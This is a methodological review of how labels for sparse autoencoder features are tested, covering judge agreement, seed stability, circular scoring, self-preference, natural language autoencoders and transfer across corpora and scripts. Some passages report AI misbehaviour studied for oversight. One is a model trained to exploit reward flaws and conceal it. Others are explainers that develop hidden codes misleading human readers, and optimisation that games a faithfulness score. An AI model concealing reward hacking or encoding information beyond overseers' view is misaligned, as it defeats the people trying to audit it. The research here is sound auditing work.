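The four models seem to agree with each other better than with people, but attenuation could produce most of that gap. People's accuracies were measured on only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature, and the models' on 100. Suppose the features' true accuracies average 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.25 (a variance of 0.0625). If a rater's true accuracy on a feature is $p$, the accuracy measured on $n$ sets has a sampling variance of $p(1-p)/n$. This averages 0.165/15 = 0.011 for a person with 15 sets and 0.165/100 = 0.0017 for a model, so the reliabilities are 0.85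 and 0.97. Even if people and models found exactly the same features easy, two models would correlate at 0.97, and a model and a person at √(0.85 × 0.97) = 0.91. The expected gap is therefore 0.06, and the actual gap between the averages for the four larger models is 0.07.

Other correlations fit this explanation. If the human scores are noisier, their correlations with any third measure should be about 7% lower than a model's. With fuzzing scores, the correlation was 0.69 for people and 0.74 for a model, which is 7% lower. With detection scores, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.59, a larger difference. These results don't rule out that models also agree because they make the same mistakes.

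In a separate comparison on 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87. This is weak evidence that people agree with each other as well as models do, because each person saw only three to five sets per feature. Under the assumptions above, four sets give a reliability of 0.60, so two people who saw different sets should correlate at about 0.60 at most. They may have seen the same sets, in which case a confusing set would have misled both. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. With just two raters, both of whom helped create the test, the human figures are only a rough standard for judging models.

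Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which the feature fires on all five passages and only the strength differs. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, raters would do no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak passage among four strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong passage among four weak ones only 13%. So for many features, the strongest passages have something in common that the weakest ones lack.

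### Comparisons with newer models

Newer judges agree with people on nearly every answer, at least on one common test. In *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators wrote their own labels for 30 features of Gemma 2 2B, then used them to predict which of 15 new passages would make each feature fire. GPT-5-mini made the same predictions from model-written labels. Its answers matched the annotators' 97.3% of the time, but its feature scores correlated with those of the three annotators at only 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86.

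Raters can agree on most answers and still rank the features differently. The average score for SAEs like these was about 0.92, so most features were near the top of the scale and had little room to differ. Changing one answer out of 15 moves a score by 0.067, which is enough to reorder many of them. The annotator with the highest match rate, 97.8%, did not have the highest correlation. Some of the differences may also come from the labels rather than the judging. When Jin and colleagues had the larger GPT-5 rescore the labels, no SAE's average changed by more than 0.01, and the correlations between the two models' scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94.

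Raters agree less when the question calls for interpretation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge descriptions of how the text that activates a feature relates to the feature's effect on the output. Two researchers rated 40 of these descriptions without seeing the model's scores or each other's. DeepSeek's pass decisions matched one researcher's on 95% of them and the other's on 92.5%. On a larger set, GPT-5.6-Sol, with the same evidence and rules, matched DeepSeek's decisions only 80.4% of the time.

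The same pattern appears in work on circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together inside a model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a kappa between people and model judges of 0.86 for task accuracy, 0.75 for the quality of a description, and 0.48 for whether a plan to validate the description was sound. People also agreed less with each other on that last question. Low agreement between people limits what a comparison with them can show, because a model can't match two people who contradict each other.

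Models can agree with each other less than people do. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), people and models marked descriptions of rituals and similar events for features such as synchronous singing. The average kappa was 0.57 between people and 0.23 between models. Judging labels is a different task, but the result shows that researchers need to measure agreement for each new kind of question.

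### Training the dictionary again

All of these comparisons keep the SAE fixed. Retraining it on the same data from different random starting values can produce different features, so a label may have no matching feature in the new SAE.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Few features were close to this average, because many reappeared in nearly every SAE and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

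Stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, also get different labels from unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5%. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. Stable features had higher detection scores, so choosing features by score tends to favour stable ones, although a high score doesn't guarantee stability.

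Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but together they occupy much the same part of the space of internal states in every SAE, so they are not simply noise. Similarly, two maps can cover the same town with grids at different angles, so that no squares match. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their firing less often.

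Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report how well dictionaries from different seeds agree. They pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choose the pairing with the highest total similarity, and average it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\!\left(d_i,\;d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the directions in the two dictionaries, $n$ is the number of features in each, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. The average was about 0.80 on Pythia-160M for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of features active per token. The researchers had selected the training settings that gave the best agreement, so other SAEs may do worse. They cite earlier work in which as few as 30% of features overlapped. The features that fired most often were the most consistent, with an average similarity of 0.96,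 compared with 0.51 for the rarest.

The same study gives the most direct evidence that a label can carry over to another dictionary. A pipeline labelled both features in each sampled pair, and a GPT model rated the similarity of the two labels' meanings from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of the dictionary, and 1.7 for pairs below 0.12.

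Comparing directions is still an indirect test of labels, because most of these comparisons use only $d_i$ and not the weights $w_i$ that determine when a feature fires. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports a stricter count, in which two features match only if their weights and their directions both have a similarity above 0.7. To test more directly whether a "deception" label depends on one training run, an auditor could train a second SAE with a new seed and check whether any of its features fires on the same passages.

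## When models write the labels and models judge them

A test of a label is *circular* to the extent that its outcome depends on the data, model or assumptions that produced the label. The table lists five things a label and its test can share, with a check for each.

| In common | How it can raise the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | The test passages resemble the ones the explainer saw | Score the label on passages of other strengths and from other sources |
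| Associations | The explainer and the judge connect the same words with the same kinds of text | Have every judge score every explainer's labels |
| The score | Someone chose or trained the label to score well with this judge | Score the final label again with a new judge and new passages |
| Standards | Researchers trust the judge only because other models agree with it | Try the judge on features of known meaning, or compare it with people |
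| Definition | Anything the feature fires on counts as an example of the label | Classify the passages before looking at the activations |

### Shared passages and shared definitions

The labelling test in *SAEBench* (2025) uses similar passages for writing labels and scoring them. The explainer receives the web passages with the strongest activations, plus others sampled in proportion to their activation. The judge, GPT-4o mini, receives 14 passages: two of the strongest, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten chosen at random. A label that fits only the feature's strong activations on web text would lose few points on this test.

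A label written from a feature's strongest passages can fail on passages ranked just below them. In a small experiment reported in *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 40 features of Gemma 3 27B from the five passages that activated each feature most strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the labels on the passages ranked sixth to fifteenth, and its detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. One feature's top three passages were about selling designs on the website Redbubble, but the seventh was a note about a software fix and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. The experiment included no labels known to be good, so the low scores may partly reflect a problem with the scoring.

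Shared definitions can make a test circular even when people do all the judging. Suppose the "deception" feature fires on a passage about haggling over a carpet. A researcher could call haggling a mild form of deception and keep the label. If the researcher does the same for every unexpected passage, no passage can refute the label, and "deception" just means whatever the feature fires on.

Naming a feature after the inputs that activate it most is a reasonable way to get a hypothesis, but testing that hypothesis requires a standard that doesn't involve the feature. For Arabic script, the standard can be a list of characters. For deception, researchers could write a definition and have people classify passages with it before anyone computes an activation. If a passage about haggling then activated the feature, people's earlier classification would determine whether that counted for or against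 the label.

### Every explainer scored by every judge

To find out whether a score depends on who judges whom, researchers can use a *crossed design*. Every explainer labels the same features, and every judge scores all the labels on the same passages. Here are invented average scores for two model families, A and B:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels by A | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Labels by B | 0.70 | 0.78 |

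The same-family pairs average 0.80 and the mixed pairs 0.72, so the same-family bonus is 0.08. If $s_{ej}$ is the average score that judge $j$ gives the labels of explainer $e$, the bonus is

$$\tfrac12\left(s_{AA}+s_{BB}-s_{AB}-s_{BA}\right)=\tfrac12(0.82+0.78-0.74-0.70)=0.08$$

Each explainer and each judge appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the result doesn't change if one explainer is better or one judge is more lenient overall.

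To measure how much a judge favors its own family's labels, it is better to keep the labels fixed and change the judge. Each family's labels score 0.08 lower when the other family's judge scores them. Comparing the scores that each judge gives to the two families makes Judge A look three times as biased, because it scores its own family's labels 0.12 higher than the other's, while Judge B's gap is 0.04. But those gaps also reflect the higher average score of A's labels, which is 0.78 against 0.74 for B's.

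This mistake can have a large effect in practice. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of older open models judge pairs of chatbot answers in a crossed design. Without holding the answers fixed, they measured a bias of 0.160 for Qwen 2.5, whose answers were the strongest in the panel, and almost none for Yi 1.5, whose answers were the weakest. With the answers held fixed, both families had a bias of 0.076.

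Studies of feature labels have so far tested only some pairings of explainer and judge. In *DECODE*, by Kim and colleagues, Llama was the only judge and also one of the explainers. Gemini Flash had the same two roles in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. Neither design can separate better labels from a same-family bonus. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Qwen and Mistral each judged only the other's labels. This keeps any same-family bonus out of the scores, but a higher score for one set of labels could reflect either a better explainer or a more lenient judge.

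A full table needs enough features to estimate the bonus precisely. Researchers can compute the bonus for each feature and then average. If the bonus has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 200 features, the standard error of the average is $0.3/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.02, so an average bonus of 0.08 has a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.12.

### What a same-family bonus shows

A model that judges chatbot answers gives an opinion, so it can favour answers from its own model family. Detection leaves less room for this because the judge has to predict which passages make the feature fire. Kim and colleagues give this as a reason to expect less bias from using Llama both to write labels and to judge them. They are right about favouritism, but their argument doesn't cover associations that the label writer and the judge share.

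Suppose a feature fires on passages full of acronyms, and the explainer labels it "institutional language". A judge from the same model family as the explainer may also connect that phrase with acronyms, and so predict the feature well. Another judge might look for bureaucratic prose and do worse. Shuffling the labels would not reveal that the score depends on the judge, because both judges use the label.

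The bonus of 0.08 shows that scores depend on the pairing of label writer and judge, but not which judge interprets the labels correctly. Judge A may find a meaning in A's labels that the words don't have for anyone else, or Judge B may misinterpret ordinary English. Having people make the same predictions from the same labels could settle this. If people do as well as Judge A, then Judge B misinterpreted the labels. If they do only as well as Judge B, then Judge A's scores exaggerate how much people can learn from the labels.

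Agreement between two competent judges is not circular in itself. Two judges who know the Arabic alphabet will agree about which passages contain Arabic script, because they can both see it in the passages. How much their agreement is worth depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is right about 90% of passages:

| Both wrong on | They agree on | Right when they agree |
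|---|---|---|
| 1% of passages (independent errors) | 82% | 99% |
| 5% | 90% | 94% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 100% | 90% |

Suppose two judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on has about a 99% chance of being right. If their errors are identical, they always agree, but the chance stays at 90%. High agreement can therefore be a worse sign than moderate agreement.

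*Error consistency* measures this overlap. If the judges' accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $c$ is the share of passages on which both are right or both are wrong, then

$$k=\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0},\qquad c_0=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $c_0$ is the value of $c$ expected from independent errors. In the table, $c_0$ is 0.82, so $k$ is 0 in the top row, 0.44 in the middle and 1 at the bottom. Computing $k$ requires knowing the right answers. In a detection test, the right answer is whether the feature fired, so a judge can apply a bad label correctly and still be marked wrong. Two good judges given the same bad label would share many errors, so researchers should measure $k$ with labels they know to be correct.

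### Self-preference and shared mistakes

Concern about models grading their own work grew after Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models better at recognising their own news summaries also preferred them more strongly. The study tested early models, and later work has lowered the estimates of the effect.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies with an extra control. Researchers usually measure self-preference on questions where the judge's own answer is worse than its rival's. But these tend to be questions that are hard for the judge, so it may be choosing almost at random. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model, and counted only the extra preference for the judge's own answer.

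On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% probability of being better, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 43.5% and 22.9 points. With this comparison as a control, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Self-preference is therefore real in some judges, but studies without the control can greatly exaggerate it.

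Newer models still show some bias towards their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judge each other's responses. Judges were modestly less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable, after allowing for differences in judges' strictness and response quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

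This suggests the judges respond mostly to the text itself. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own model family as to other answers. Controlling for this difference cut the estimated family effect by 61%, which is consistent with judges favouring familiar wording but doesn't prove it. If the same applies to labels, removing the explainer's name won't make a judge independent.

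A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and more accurate models agreed considerably more often. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

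Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would often choose the same ones too. Errors in the answer key would also make good models agree on supposedly wrong answers. Even so, the study found that when a model's answers served as the answer key, it overrated most models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors they shared as correct. It also underrated better models, because it sometimes marked their correct answers wrong.

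Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to include which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. However, Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

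Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither they nor the studies of self-preference involved feature labels. These studies are a good reason to run a crossed design on labels, but we can't use them to estimate how large the bonus would be.

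### The best of ten labels

Choosing the highest-scoring label can inflate the reported score even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose an explainer writes ten equally good labels for a feature, each with a true score of 0.70, and each measured score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the winning label will score about 0.85, which is 0.15 above its true score because of chance.

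The inflation grows with the number of attempts. With the same noise, it would be about 0.08 for the best of three labels and 0.20 for the best of 25. Choi and colleagues gave their human expert roughly three attempts and their trained explainer roughly 25. Reporting the same scores used to choose the labels can produce a gap of 0.11 between equally good explainers if one gets 25 attempts and the other gets three.

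Choosing the best label is still worthwhile when the labels really differ. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the errors, $\tau$ that of the true scores, and $m$ the average highest value among the same number of standard normal draws (1.54 for ten). The winner's score is then too high by

$$\frac{m\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1, the winner appears to be 0.22 better than the average label, but half of that improvement is luck.

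New passages remove the error due to the choice of passages, but they can't correct a judge's lasting biases. For example, if a judge does unusually well with labels written as word lists, choosing by its scores will favour word lists, and they will keep scoring well with that judge on any passages. A researcher therefore also needs a new judge, and should use it to score only the winning label. Scoring all ten labels again and reporting the best would bring back the same problem.

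Training on a score selects for it much more strongly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tried to make a model's descriptions of internal states depend more on specific facts. One method kept the descriptions that scored best on an automatic measure of this dependence, and another used the measure as a training reward. Both raised the score, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. The model had merged and repackaged its sentences, which changed what the measure counted.

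In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a model judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, an easy way to avoid false claims. Applying it only for the last 50 rounds made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little harm on most other tests.

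### Tests with known answers

Comparing judges with each other can't reveal a mistake they all make or a misleading label they all agree on, so validation has to include something other than another model's opinion. Jin and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with both people and GPT-5. The comparison with people was more informative, because GPT-5 may make similar mistakes. Such a check also applies only to the judge and task tested. *SAEBench* supports its use of GPT-4o mini by citing the agreement that Paulo and colleagues found between people and models, but the main judge in that study was Llama.

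Another option is to build a feature with a known meaning. Schwettmann and colleagues did this in 2023 with FIND, a benchmark of artificial functions on numbers and text, each with a correct description. Some functions include noise or behave differently in a small part of their input range, as a real feature might. An *interpretability agent*, a language model that can choose inputs, observe the results and revise its description, sometimes worked out a function's structure. But the descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local exceptions. The study tested models from 2023, so its results don't show how well current agents would do.

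Researchers could test a judge the same way. They could take a function that fires on the names of rivers in Africa and give the judge four labels: the correct one, "rivers", "the Nile" and "lakes in Africa". A good judge should score the correct label highest. Giving two judges the same test would also show whether they err on the same passages. The test's weakness is that artificial functions, like the neurons of known function that Oikarinen and colleagues used, may be easier to describe than many real features.

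Researchers can test agents that investigate whole models by training a known behavior into a model and asking the agent to find its cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The investigating agent was built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the test and so could not repeat the answer from it.

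Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes found the cause without access to the training data. SAE features did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. The validation of its grading was partly circular, because two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until Opus matched their grades. The match on those 22 reports therefore doesn't show how well Opus graded the others. The researchers could have tested this by grading another set by hand after finalizing the instructions.

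### Text that lets a model rebuild an activation

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has a test built into its training. Here "activation" means the whole list of numbers at one layer for one token, not the value of a single feature. One model, the *verbaliser*, turns this list $h$ into a few short paragraphs. Another, the *reconstructor*, reads only the paragraphs and tries to rebuild the list. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt list $\hat h$ close to $h$. The usual measure is the share of variance explained,

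$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average list. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic explains the design by saying that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no direct way to check a description of it.

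Good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that the reconstructor interprets the text as a person would. In some of the team's early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, they first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting from its initial style. The text is readable because of these measures, and some of its content may reflect Opus's guesses about how models think.

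The team checked for a hidden code by shuffling the paragraphs, rewording them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information was not mainly in unusual wording or word order. But a code can also consist of ordinary false statements. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a letter" whenever a story contains a key, and the reconstructor has learned to treat letters as keys. A French translation would still mention a letter, so the reconstructor could still recover the key, but either version would mislead a human reader.

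Dingeto found such codes in all five runs with standard training, in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. To detect them, he used a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser. Changing a coded statement affected reconstruction in 53 to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8 to 23% with the independent one. True statements kept their effect, so the drop was not just because the independent reconstructor was worse at using the text. Researchers who train an explainer on a simulator's score could run the same check by giving the explainer's labels to a simulator with different training.

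These toy results don't show that the NLAs for large models use codes. Dingeto reports a different problem in a published NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. He changed specific claims in its descriptions one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes clearly affected reconstruction. The true share may be several times higher, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on reconstruction, but masking their content words made it much worse, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general topic. If so, a description can get names, numbers and quotations wrong with little effect on its score.

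The Claude NLAs have a similar weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the NLAs' claims about the input text. They found that a substantial share were false, and that this share stayed about the same throughout training. Broad claims about the topic were right more often than specific details. For a passage on Korean history, one description mentioned a famous chronicle that was not in the passage. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

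Claims about what the model is doing are even harder to check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can be good enough to pick out an activation while being wrong about its role. One example is a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of those words alone, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

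Some evidence suggests that NLA text captures more than the topic. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation, after which Opus gave odd numbers more often. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the description had identified something that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that what it identified could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about rewards, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

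NLAs also don't just repeat the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of the same model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The NLA produced three different answers for identical text, so the difference must have come from the activations.

Tests by Bazzani and Mossing show that reconstruction is a poor guide to how useful an NLA's text is. Qwen3-8B usually identified a writer's native language, a blog author's age group and a book's period more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few of its activations than from the document itself. Results on all the tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLA got worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind the model's answers to maths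 problems. Someone choosing a version of the NLA by reconstruction alone would therefore have picked a later one that was less informative on those two tests.

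## Whether a label holds on new inputs

An explainer is usually given a few dozen passages from one corpus, often the ones that activate the feature most strongly, but readers take the label it writes to describe the feature in any text. Whether this is justified is part of what Messick called generalizability. Van der Ben and colleagues found that both labels and scores can change when the passages come from another corpus. A more direct test is to keep the label fixed and check its predictions on new kinds of text.

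### One neuron, three meanings

The classic warning about top examples, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), predates automated labels. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels through BERT, a language model from 2018. They then studied neurons in BERT's last layer, which has 768, by looking for what the ten sentences with the highest activations had in common.

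On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, characters pulled a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie out of briefcases and pockets. An explainer could have written a plausible label from any one of these lists, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

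Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained random sentences or those that most strongly activated a neuron or direction. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets for neurons and 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences. They also found one in 82% of the 33 sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of neurons. A clear pattern among top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

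The annotators counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the corpora. This average is based on little data. Only five of the 25 neuron sets came from Quora, so at most five neurons can have had sets from all four corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's internal space. Each corpus occupies its own region of that space, and similar sentences lie close together within the region. The sentences farthest out in any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic.

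*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead attributes the conflicting patterns to subtle polysemanticity. If neuron 221 does respond to songs, dates and pockets, each label is correct but incomplete, whereas if the geometric explanation is right, a label may be wrong even in its own corpus. Checking the neuron on a fresh sample of Quora questions about songs, rather than only the top ten, would help distinguish the two explanations.

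Some meanings held across corpora. The researchers divided each corpus into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each band. In a single corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora, but that is still far more than chance would produce across all four.

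A more varied corpus may reduce the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes this argument about its own corpus, the Pile, which combines many text collections, but concedes that a neuron could still activate most strongly on only one kind of text. The percentages from BERT probably don't apply to SAE features, which are zero on nearly every token.

### The same sentence in two scripts

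Switching from Quora to novels changes topic, style and vocabulary at once. Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne (2026) used this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* to test features of Gemma 3 27B from SAEs with 16,384 features each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, as a check, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the labels.

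The test used 300 sentences with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected. Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified their labels, and Karne kept the features whose labels described content rather than, say, spelling or a particular language. Karne counted a miss whenever a feature failed to fire on another version of the same sentence, which required no model judge. The table gives the percentage of misses for features with Sonnet's labels.

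| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to the selection, which required features to fire in English and Russian but not in Serbian. The selection doesn't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts. In layer 53, features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones, with a 95% interval of 1.23 to 1.48. The 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 also showed a gap that grew with depth.

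Most of the response transferred. In layer 53, the features fired on 65% of the Cyrillic sentences but only 4% of unrelated ones. Script also had a fairly small effect on the whole set of active features. Averaged over layers, 73% of the features active in either Serbian version were active in both, compared with 63% for an English sentence and its paraphrase and 50% for Serbian and Russian. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) had used the same design with only 30 sentences.

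Karne suggests that features work less well on forms the model saw less often in training. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages, and Cyrillic is the less common script for Serbian online. This explanation fits the order of the results, but the study doesn't test it.

Another limitation is that the test measured activation only at the last token of each sentence. A feature that fired on "athletes" in the middle of a sentence and was zero at the end would count as a miss. Some misses may therefore be features that did respond to the sentence, but at an earlier token.

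### Did the label fail, or the feature?

A missed sentence may not contain what the label describes, so a miss doesn't show that the label's prediction was wrong. Karne therefore inspected 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence at least partly contained the labelled concept in only 58%.

In one of the study's examples, a feature labelled "airport" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence that mentions Timbuktu's airport, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The feature missed a concept that was present. In another example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on three versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one. That sentence doesn't fit the label in any language, so the main fault is that the label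 leaves out something the feature responds to.

The miss rates in the table therefore measure how consistently features fire, not how often labels are wrong. The labels served only to select the features, which also explains why switching to Gemini's labels hardly changed the results. To estimate how often the labels' predictions fail, someone would have to check which sentences contain the labelled concept, including those on which the feature fired. The figure of 58% is rough, because one person made all the judgements and could see which script each feature had missed.

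### Firing on similar text

Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by leaving the label out of the prompt. They show GPT-4.1 mini a feature's real examples and ask it to write similar passages, keeping whatever the examples share and varying only what the examples vary. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of these new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding an automated label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this happened because some labels were too general.

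In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with ordinary label scores. Noise is part of the reason, since with ten new passages per feature, an estimate of a true sensitivity of 0.87 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.87\times0.13/10}$, or about 0.11. Some label scores also seem to have been too low, because most features with low label scores but high sensitivity looked interpretable on inspection.

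Eight features had label scores above 0.9 but fired on none of their new passages. For three of these, the passages may have been unsuitable because they opened with the words meant to activate the feature, with no context before them. Unsuitable passages probably don't explain most failures, since raters in the human check judged only one of 62 failed passages to be unrelated to the feature's real examples. The raters also judged all 16 passages written for other features to be unrelated or only weakly related, so they were not simply generous.

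Features were less sensitive in larger SAEs. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs showed the same trend. At a given size, SAEs with more features active per token had higher sensitivity.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite for GPT-2's rarer features. They used SAEs that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features, and varied $k$ and dictionary size separately. When they raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the share of these rarer features that still fired after a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Quadrupling the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features made almost no difference.

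The studies may disagree because they tested different things. The GPT-2 dictionaries were far smaller, and the drop was concentrated in features that fired on 0.5 to 5% of inputs. The researchers also averaged the model's internal states over each text before applying the SAE, whereas people normally apply it to one token at a time. Neither study covers the rarest features, so there is no good estimate of how sensitive those are.

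In the GPT-2 study, paraphrasing silenced 94% of the activations closest to the cut-off for staying active, but fewer than 1% of those farthest above it. A label tested only on paraphrases of the passages that activate a feature most strongly could therefore seem more reliable than it is.

### A transfer test for any label

These studies suggest a test that an auditor could apply to any label before relying on it. The auditor first writes down what the label covers, including languages and kinds of text, what counts as firing on a passage, and what results would count as failure. People who haven't seen the activations then collect or check the test passages. Here is the test for "deception":

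| New input | Prediction | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
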